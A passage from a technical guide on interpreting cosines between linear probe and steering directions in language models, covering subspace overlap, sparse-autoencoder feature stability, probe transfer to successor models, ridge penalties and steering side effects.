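Each contribution is the cosine within the group multiplied by the share of the vectors' squared length that lies in that group. If the two vectors have different shares, the multiplier is the square root of the product of the shares. The table shows two invented pairs of probes in 4,096 dimensions.

| Principal components | Pair 1: share of squared length | Pair 1: cosine within group | Pair 1: contribution | Pair 2: share of squared length | Pair 2: cosine within group | Pair 2: contribution |
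|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 11 to 100 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.40 | −0.75 | −0.30 |
| 101 to 4,096 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.10 | 1.00 | | 0.02 |

Both pairs of probes have a low overall cosine. The probes of pair 1 are nearly identical in the ten components along which the activations vary most. If the variance per component is 50 in the first group, 1 in the second and 0.05 in the third, the covariance-weighted cosine of pair 1 is 0.89. The probes of pair 2 agree in one group and are opposed in another, so the two contributions almost cancel.

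Cosines between unrelated directions vary more within a small group of components. For ten components, their standard deviation is 0.32, so a cosine of 0.4 within the first group would be weak evidence that the directions are related. Researchers should fix the groups before they look at the cosines, since some group will always show the highest value, even if the directions are unrelated.

The same formula works for a probe that reads several layers at once, with one group per layer. If each layer has its own probe, a list of the cosines by layer is enough. Averaging the cosines over layers would hide a change with depth like the one in the sycophancy comparison described earlier.

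Splitting can also help interpret the joint probe. In a domain with difference of means δ, the average scores of true and false statements differ by w·δ, which is the sum of w_g·δ_g over the groups. If the same groups contribute most of this difference in every domain, the probe may be reading a shared variable, but if the main groups differ between domains, the probe is adding up separate features.

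### Comparing planes instead of lines

When a concept has several directions in each of two datasets, comparing them one by one can miss the overlap, so it is better to compare the subspaces they span. Let the columns of V_A be *k* orthonormal directions (length 1 and at right angles to one another) that span the subspace for dataset A, and let V_B be the same for dataset B. The singular values of V_AᵀV_B are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions at right angles to those already used in the same subspace.

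The overlap score summarises these angles in one number:

overlap = ‖V_AᵀV_B‖² / k,

where the squared Frobenius norm ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the matrix entries. It equals the average squared cosine of the principal angles. The score is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are completely orthogonal. For k = 1 it is the square of the ordinary cosine.

```
QA, _ = np.linalg.qr(WA)     # columns of WA: k directions
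QB, _ = np.linalg.qr(WB)     # in the same coordinates
cosines = np.linalg.svd(QA.T @ QB, compute_uv=False)
overlap = (cosines ** 2).sum() / k
```

For two random subspaces, the expected score is k/d. The matrix has k² entries, each the cosine between two unrelated directions, with an average square of 1/d. The squares therefore sum to k²/d on average, and dividing by k gives k/d. In 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.0012 for five directions and 0.016 for 64. Training makes some probe directions more likely than others, so probes trained on shuffled labels give a more realistic baseline here too.

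Suppose that two rounds of nullspace projection on dataset A give the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0), and that two rounds on dataset B give the same directions in the opposite order. The cosine between the two first probes is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and so is the cosine between the two second probes. But V_AᵀV_B has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the overlap is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, which means the two planes are identical.

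Matching the directions in the best order would fix this case, but not every case. If dataset B gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), no pair has an absolute cosine above 0.8, but the overlap is still (0.36 + 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.36) / 2 = 1.

If dataset B instead gives (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), the planes share one line and are otherwise orthogonal, so the overlap is 0.5. That is the chance value for two planes in four dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions it would be about a thousand times the chance value.

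A high overlap is weaker evidence than a high cosine because overlap ignores sign and position within the subspace. Two planes can coincide even if the concept raises activations along a line in one dataset and lowers them along the same line in the other. Like the plain cosine, overlap also depends on the coordinates. Using the data's covariance as the inner product removes this dependence, because the principal cosines then become the canonical correlations between the two sets of probe scores.

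### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Sparse autoencoders give a large-scale example of directions that change while the subspace they span stays roughly the same. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers treat each dictionary vector, or feature, as a candidate concept.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same activations from the language model GPT-2, changing only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if some feature there had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

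The unstable features mattered less to the network than the stable ones. Removing them harmed the reconstruction of the activations much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. But the unstable features were not random, since a classifier trained on one run to pick them out from their vectors alone worked about as well on another run. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also captured the unstable features of other runs well.

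However, the unstable features have an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, or 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A random 450-dimensional subspace would contain, on average, 59% of a vector's squared length, so only overlap well above that is evidence of a reproducible subspace.

Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial dataset to show more clearly how the instability can arise. They built activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The features in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time, but the subspaces learned for them were more similar across runs than expected by chance. Many sets of vectors in a plane can rebuild the same activations almost equally well, and the starting weights determine which set a run finds. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim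 that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

A low cosine between the "deception" features of two autoencoders is weak evidence that one of them lacks the concept. A useful check is how much of one feature's squared length lies in the span of k related features from the other autoencoder, compared with the chance value k/d, where d is the dimension of the activation space.

Separate directions can also be related in a way that neither cosines nor subspace overlap would reveal. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes can read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares is empty, the current player's or the opponent's, using 64 × 3 = 192 directions.

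Lee and colleagues trained a different kind of probe that learns one vector for each square, one vector for each of the three states, and a shared rule for combining them. It matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters. The 192 directions computed from these parts closely match those of the separately trained linear probes. The 192 directions are therefore not necessarily 192 unrelated features, although Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself stores the board as squares and states.

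## Testing a weak cosine by transfer and by intervention

Most conclusions people draw from a weak cosine are about how the probes behave or how the network works, and each needs its own test. The table lists these conclusions from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Test | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The two weight vectors differ. | Put both in the same coordinates and compare their cosine with the cosine between probes from separate halves of one dataset. | The cosine is clearly below the split-half value. |
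| The probes rank examples differently. | Score the same new inputs with both probes, and measure each probe's AUROC on the other's dataset. | The scores correlate weakly within each class, or the AUROC drops. |
| The data differ in something besides the concept. | Match the datasets in length, topic and wording, then refit both probes with the same method and penalty. | The cosine rises towards the split-half value. |
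| The network has no shared direction for the concept. | Train one probe on several datasets and test it on one left out. | The probe stays near chance on every left-out dataset, however varied the training data. |
| The network uses separate mechanisms. | Change the activations along each direction and measure both behaviours. | Each change affects its own behaviour and not the other. |

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, probes from the late layers had closely aligned weights, and each predicted held-out preferences well from the activations of the other late layers. But probes can also transfer well when their weights differ, as Tsatsos found when he moved probes between models.

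The claim that no shared direction exists is hard to establish, because a failed search may only mean that the training data were too narrow. The claim about mechanisms needs an intervention, because a probe only reads activations, and a property can be readable from a direction that has no effect on the network's output.

### Moving a probe from a base model to its successors

People often try to infer transfer from the cosine, but it can be measured directly. Tsatsos tested whether an auditor could keep using a probe for harmful requests after a successor replaced the base model. He trained probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". He then applied each probe, with the base model's scaling, to a distilled reasoning model and to the developer's instruction-tuned chat model.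 He tested each probe only on a type of prompt that was absent from its training data.

In the table, rotation is the angle between the two models' difference-of-means directions. Class separation is the distance between the classes' average scores, in units of the scores' spread. The share kept is the transferred probe's class separation divided by that of a probe trained on the successor. The predicted share is the cosine of the rotation angle.

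| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUROC change | Predicted share | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | 82% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | 86% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | −0.006 | 83% | 91% |
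| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | +0.017 | 91% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | +0.027 | 95% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | +0.006 | 96% | 99% |

The probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on their own base models. The changes after transfer were small and showed no clear relation to the angle. The probes may still have lost some performance, since Tsatsos's intervals include a loss of up to 0.045 for one distilled model, and he considers the intervals too narrow because his training sets overlap. On 1,974 prompts from another benchmark, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

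He also checked whether the rotation was specific to safety, using 38 control directions built from labels unrelated to harm. For 35 of them, he split the eight groups of prompts into two sets of four in every possible way and labelled each prompt by its set. The other three labels were whether a prompt began with "How", whether it contained a capitalised word after the first, and whether it was longer than the median. Under distillation, the safety direction rotated slightly more than the directions for all 35 splits in three families and slightly less in the fourth, by a cosine of about 0.01. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. A rotation of 30° to 35° is therefore typical of directions in these models under distillation and is not evidence that distillation changed safety in particular.

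Successful transfer also doesn't show what a probe detects. A probe that partly detects alarming phrasing can transfer well if both models represent that phrasing in the same way. On XSTest, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On the other prompts, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the base probes flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sounded harmful but were benign.

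### Where the cos θ prediction comes from

Suppose the successor's two classes are Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, and their means differ by δ. A transferred probe *w* of length 1 at an angle θ to δ separates the classes' average scores by |δ| cos θ. Scores within each class have standard deviation σ, so the separation in standard deviations is |δ| cos θ / σ. The best probe points along δ and has a separation of |δ| / σ, so the transferred probe keeps a fraction cos θ of that separation.

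*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves a closely related result for a probe that separates squares from circles among red shapes. The same probe separates the means of blue squares and blue circles in proportion to the cosine between the red and blue difference-of-means directions.

Losing some of the separation lowers AUROC less than one might expect. A probe trained on the distilled Llama model had an AUROC of 0.930. Keeping 82% of its separation would give 0.886, and the transferred probe's actual AUROC was 0.897. Under the same assumptions, a cosine of 0.5 would give 0.77 and a cosine of 0.2 would give 0.62. The study's rotations correspond to cosines of 0.82 to 0.96, so its good transfer results don't imply that probes with a cosine of 0.2 would also transfer well.

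On distilled models, the transferred probes kept 6 to 16 percentage points more than cos θ in all four families. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, so it did not affect the probe's output.

But the share also depends on how well a new probe could use the rotated part. Suppose the base model's difference of means is (3, 0), the successor's is (3, 1.73), and the probe's weights are (1, 0). The difference of means rotates by 30°, but if the first coordinate has variance 1, the probe's class separation is 3 in both models. The best probe on the successor has a separation of √(9 + 3/v), where *v* is the variance of the second coordinate.

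- If v = 1, the clouds are round and the old probe keeps 87%, which is cos 30°.
- If v = 9, the new component is too noisy to help much and the old probe keeps 98%.
- If v = 0.1, a new probe gains a great deal and the old one keeps only 48%.

A probe beats the prediction when the rotation is toward directions along which the activations vary a lot, and does worse when the activations vary little along those directions. A poor reference probe can also raise the share. Tsatsos trained the reference probe on about 400 prompts with thousands of coordinates, so it probably fell short of the best possible probe.

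The excess over cos θ is also less certain than it looks in the table. For the distilled models, each family's share has a margin of error of 11 to 19 percentage points. For the instruction-tuned models, the difference from cos θ was positive in two families and negative in the other two. Tsatsos presents the pattern as exploratory.

### Transfer between unrelated models

Researchers can also move probes between models that share no coordinates, using a fitted map of the kind described earlier. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted such maps on neutral text between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, which come from different model families. They converted each probe as a weight vector and each difference of means as a displacement.

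The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's AUROC above chance. The transferred differences of means kept a smaller share of their steering effect in 11 of the 12 pairs of models. Directions may therefore transfer better between models for reading a concept than for changing it. The evidence is weak, though, because the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance classified only three pairs and left nine inconclusive.

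### Why an unregularised probe prefers quiet directions

A probe can be accurate even on new data while intervening along its direction has no effect on the model's output. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) traced this to the lack of a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. They studied least-squares probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth, with and without this penalty.

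The effect is easiest to derive along the principal components, because the activations' coordinates are uncorrelated there and each weight can be fitted separately. Let *zⱼ* be example *j*'s coordinate along one component and *fⱼ* the target, both with mean zero, for *n* examples. The weight *w* on that component minimises

Σⱼ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives w (Σⱼ zⱼ² + λ) = Σⱼ zⱼfⱼ. Dividing both sides by *n* turns the sums into a variance and a covariance:

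w = covariance / (variance + λ/n).

If a component is unrelated to the target, their sample covariance is still not exactly zero. Its typical size is σ_v σ_f / √n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Without a penalty, the weight is this covariance divided by σ_v², so its typical size is σ_f / (σ_v √n), which grows as the component varies less. With a penalty, the denominator can't fall below λ/n, so the weight goes to zero as σ_v does.

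Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has variance 1. A useful component has variance 4 and covariance 0.8 with the target, so its weight without a penalty is 0.2. An unrelated component with standard deviation 0.01 typically gets a weight of 1.1 by chance, more than five times the useful component's weight. With a penalty of λ = 10,000, the weights become 0.15 and 0.00009. Many such low-variance components can together determine the direction of an unpenalised probe.

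As the penalty λ grows very large, each component's weight becomes proportional to its covariance with the target, so a component that varies a lot but is unrelated to the target still gets almost no weight.

### What happened when they changed the activations

Emneby and colleagues tested the probes in a small transformer and in Llama-2-7B. The small transformer has four layers and 64 numbers per activation, and was trained to predict symbols from a process with three hidden states. To predict well, it must track the probability of each state. Because these probabilities can be calculated exactly, the researchers knew what the model should output after any change to them. They moved the activations so that the probe read a chosen set of probabilities, then compared the model's output with the correct output for that set.

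One experiment on Llama-2-7B used the names of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999 and the model's activations at layer 8. It replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with the same component from another person's, then checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved to the other person's decade.

The comparison method is distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by optimising the result of the intervention rather than by predicting the target from the activations. The table gives the mean squared errors. In the small transformer, each method finds a plane, and the angle is the larger of the two principal angles.

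| Model and direction | Prediction error | Error after intervention | Variance along direction | Angle to the direction found by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, no penalty | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer, found by intervention | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
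| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B, found by intervention | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The unpenalised probes predicted best, but intervening with them had almost no effect. In Llama-2-7B, the error after intervention was the same as with no intervention. Emneby and colleagues also searched the span of the 100 components with the largest weights in that probe for any combination that changed the output, and found none.

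Testing on held-out data reveals the problem only sometimes. In Llama-2-7B, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new people, while the ridge probe's hardly changed (0.27 to 0.28). In the small transformer, the unpenalised probe predicted about ten times better than ridge even on held-out sequences, but intervening with it had no effect on the output.

In the small transformer, a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 92% of the probe's squared weight. Sampling noise can't explain this result, because the data consisted of every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. The component's standard deviation is about a billionth, so the probe may be reading numerical residue, but Emneby and colleagues leave the source open.

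The study covers one language model and one attribute, and its theory is for least-squares probes with continuous targets, whereas most probes are logistic regressions. The ridge probe in Llama-2-7B only halved the error. Emneby and colleagues chose each penalty by its result under intervention, so their method still requires interventions. The derivation explains why unpenalised probes go wrong but doesn't guarantee that penalised ones find the directions the network uses.

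The angles in the table also imply that the two Llama-2-7B probes are at least 58° apart, so their cosine is at most 0.52. This low cosine is due entirely to the penalty.

### Which direction to intervene on

Intervening along a probe's weights can also fail when the network does use the concept, because the difference of means is usually a better steering direction. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a series of directions that shifts from near Fisher's discriminant to the difference of means as the ridge penalty grows. They compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction would appear better just because it was applied more strongly.

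For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as the best probing directions were in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact best steering direction was less stable. For sentiment, a direction partway along the series steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, but the gain shrank or vanished when probing and steering used matched texts.

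To test whether two concepts have separate mechanisms, it is better to start from the two differences of means than from two sets of logistic-regression weights. The researcher then measures how each direction changes the behaviour linked to its own concept and the behaviour linked to the other. Random directions with the same effect on neutral text provide the baseline. If neither direction changes the behaviour linked to its own concept, the experiment cannot show whether the mechanisms are separate.

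### A cosine of 0.20 between two orientation probes

The driving-scene study shows that a weak cosine can fit several explanations. Theodoridis and colleagues trained one probe to tell whether a pedestrian faced left or right and another to do the same for a bicycle. The cosine between the two probes was at most 0.20 in all six models. It was usually higher than the cosine between probes for different concepts, but well below the values for other matched pairs. They interpret this result as consistent with weak encoding of orientation, and say that the probes did not capture the underlying concept.

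The accuracies partly support them. At the last layer, probes on the last token were right 60% to 67% of the time for pedestrians and 75% to 87% for bicycles, compared with 50% for guessing. The bicycle probe therefore found something about orientation, but it is unclear whether the pedestrian probe found the same thing less reliably.

Noise alone could account for much of the low cosine. If the true accuracies are 65% and 80%, the round-noise formula from the discussion of noise ceilings, applied to 400 training images per class and the 2,048 coordinates of the last token, gives a cosine of only about 0.3 between two noisy estimates of the same direction. If the noise were confined to 100 directions, this ceiling would be about 0.75. The observed 0.20 could therefore correspond to a true cosine of about 0.7 or one below 0.3. The formula is for differences of means, so these figures are only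 a rough guide, but they show that the ceiling has to be measured.

These checks would test the interpretation:

1. **Coordinates.** Map both weight vectors back to raw coordinates before the comparison.
2. **Noise.** Fit each probe on two halves of its images, keeping both versions of a scene in the same half, and compare 0.20 with the resulting ceiling.
3. **Transfer.** Apply the pedestrian probe to bicycles and the bicycle probe to pedestrians. An AUROC well above 0.5 would show that they share something despite the low cosine.
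4. **A third object.** Train a joint probe on pedestrians and bicycles, then test it on cars.
5. **Layer.** Repeat the comparison in the middle of the vision encoder, where probes that kept the left and right halves of the image separate read orientation better at short distances.
6. **Intervention.** Push the activations along the pedestrian direction and see whether the model's description of a bicycle changes.

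The last check may be impossible in these models, because there are no mechanisms to compare if a model doesn't use orientation in its answers. The models answered the orientation questions at about chance level (38% to 53% accuracy), and steering along the orientation directions did not have the expected effect.

The presence probes are a better case for intervention. In InternVL3.5, the probes for a pedestrian and a traffic barrel had an unusually low cosine, but steering with each probe still changed how the model described the corresponding object in every valid trial (50 of 50 and 48 of 48). The test was generous, because Theodoridis and colleagues counted a trial as successful if any of five steering strengths worked. Steering each object with the other's direction would show whether the model has a shared representation of presence or only a separate one for each object.

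### Similar effects from different directions, and the reverse

Directions with a weak cosine can have similar effects on behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared a steering direction built specifically against sycophancy with directions for critical personas. Steering with the persona directions achieved 68% to 98% of the targeted direction's effect, although their cosines with it were all below 0.17 in absolute value. The paper concludes that the directions are geometrically separate, but does not conclude that they work through distinct mechanisms.

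Two orthogonal directions can have the same effect on a model's output because later layers transform the activations. For example, if the output is x₁ + x₂, equal steps along the orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) change it by the same amount. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that orthogonal features of sparse autoencoders can have identical effects on the output, to a first approximation.

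A high cosine doesn't show that two directions have the same effect, either. If the output is x₂, steps along (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have opposite effects despite a cosine of 0.98. Even when two directions have similar effects, they may produce them through different mechanisms. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors at different layers of a mathematics model to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning. Except for the one at the last layer, the vectors shifted the final activations in similar ways, with cosines of at least 0.75, but the paper found evidence that vectors at different layers relied on different learned mechanisms.

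Even when two directions are orthogonal, intervening on one can affect the other, because changing one concept can alter what later layers compute about another. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found this effect when steering with individual features.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering one behaviour changed another, for many pairs of behaviours in three language models. The cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in these side effects. Cosine is symmetric, but the effects often were not. Among pairs where both effects were statistically significant, 18% to 26% had opposite signs, so steering towards the first behaviour might increase the second while steering towards the second decreased the first. A steering direction's cosine with the refusal direction also did not correlate positively with its measured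 effect on refusal. A low cosine with a safety direction is therefore no evidence that a steering vector leaves safety behaviour unchanged.
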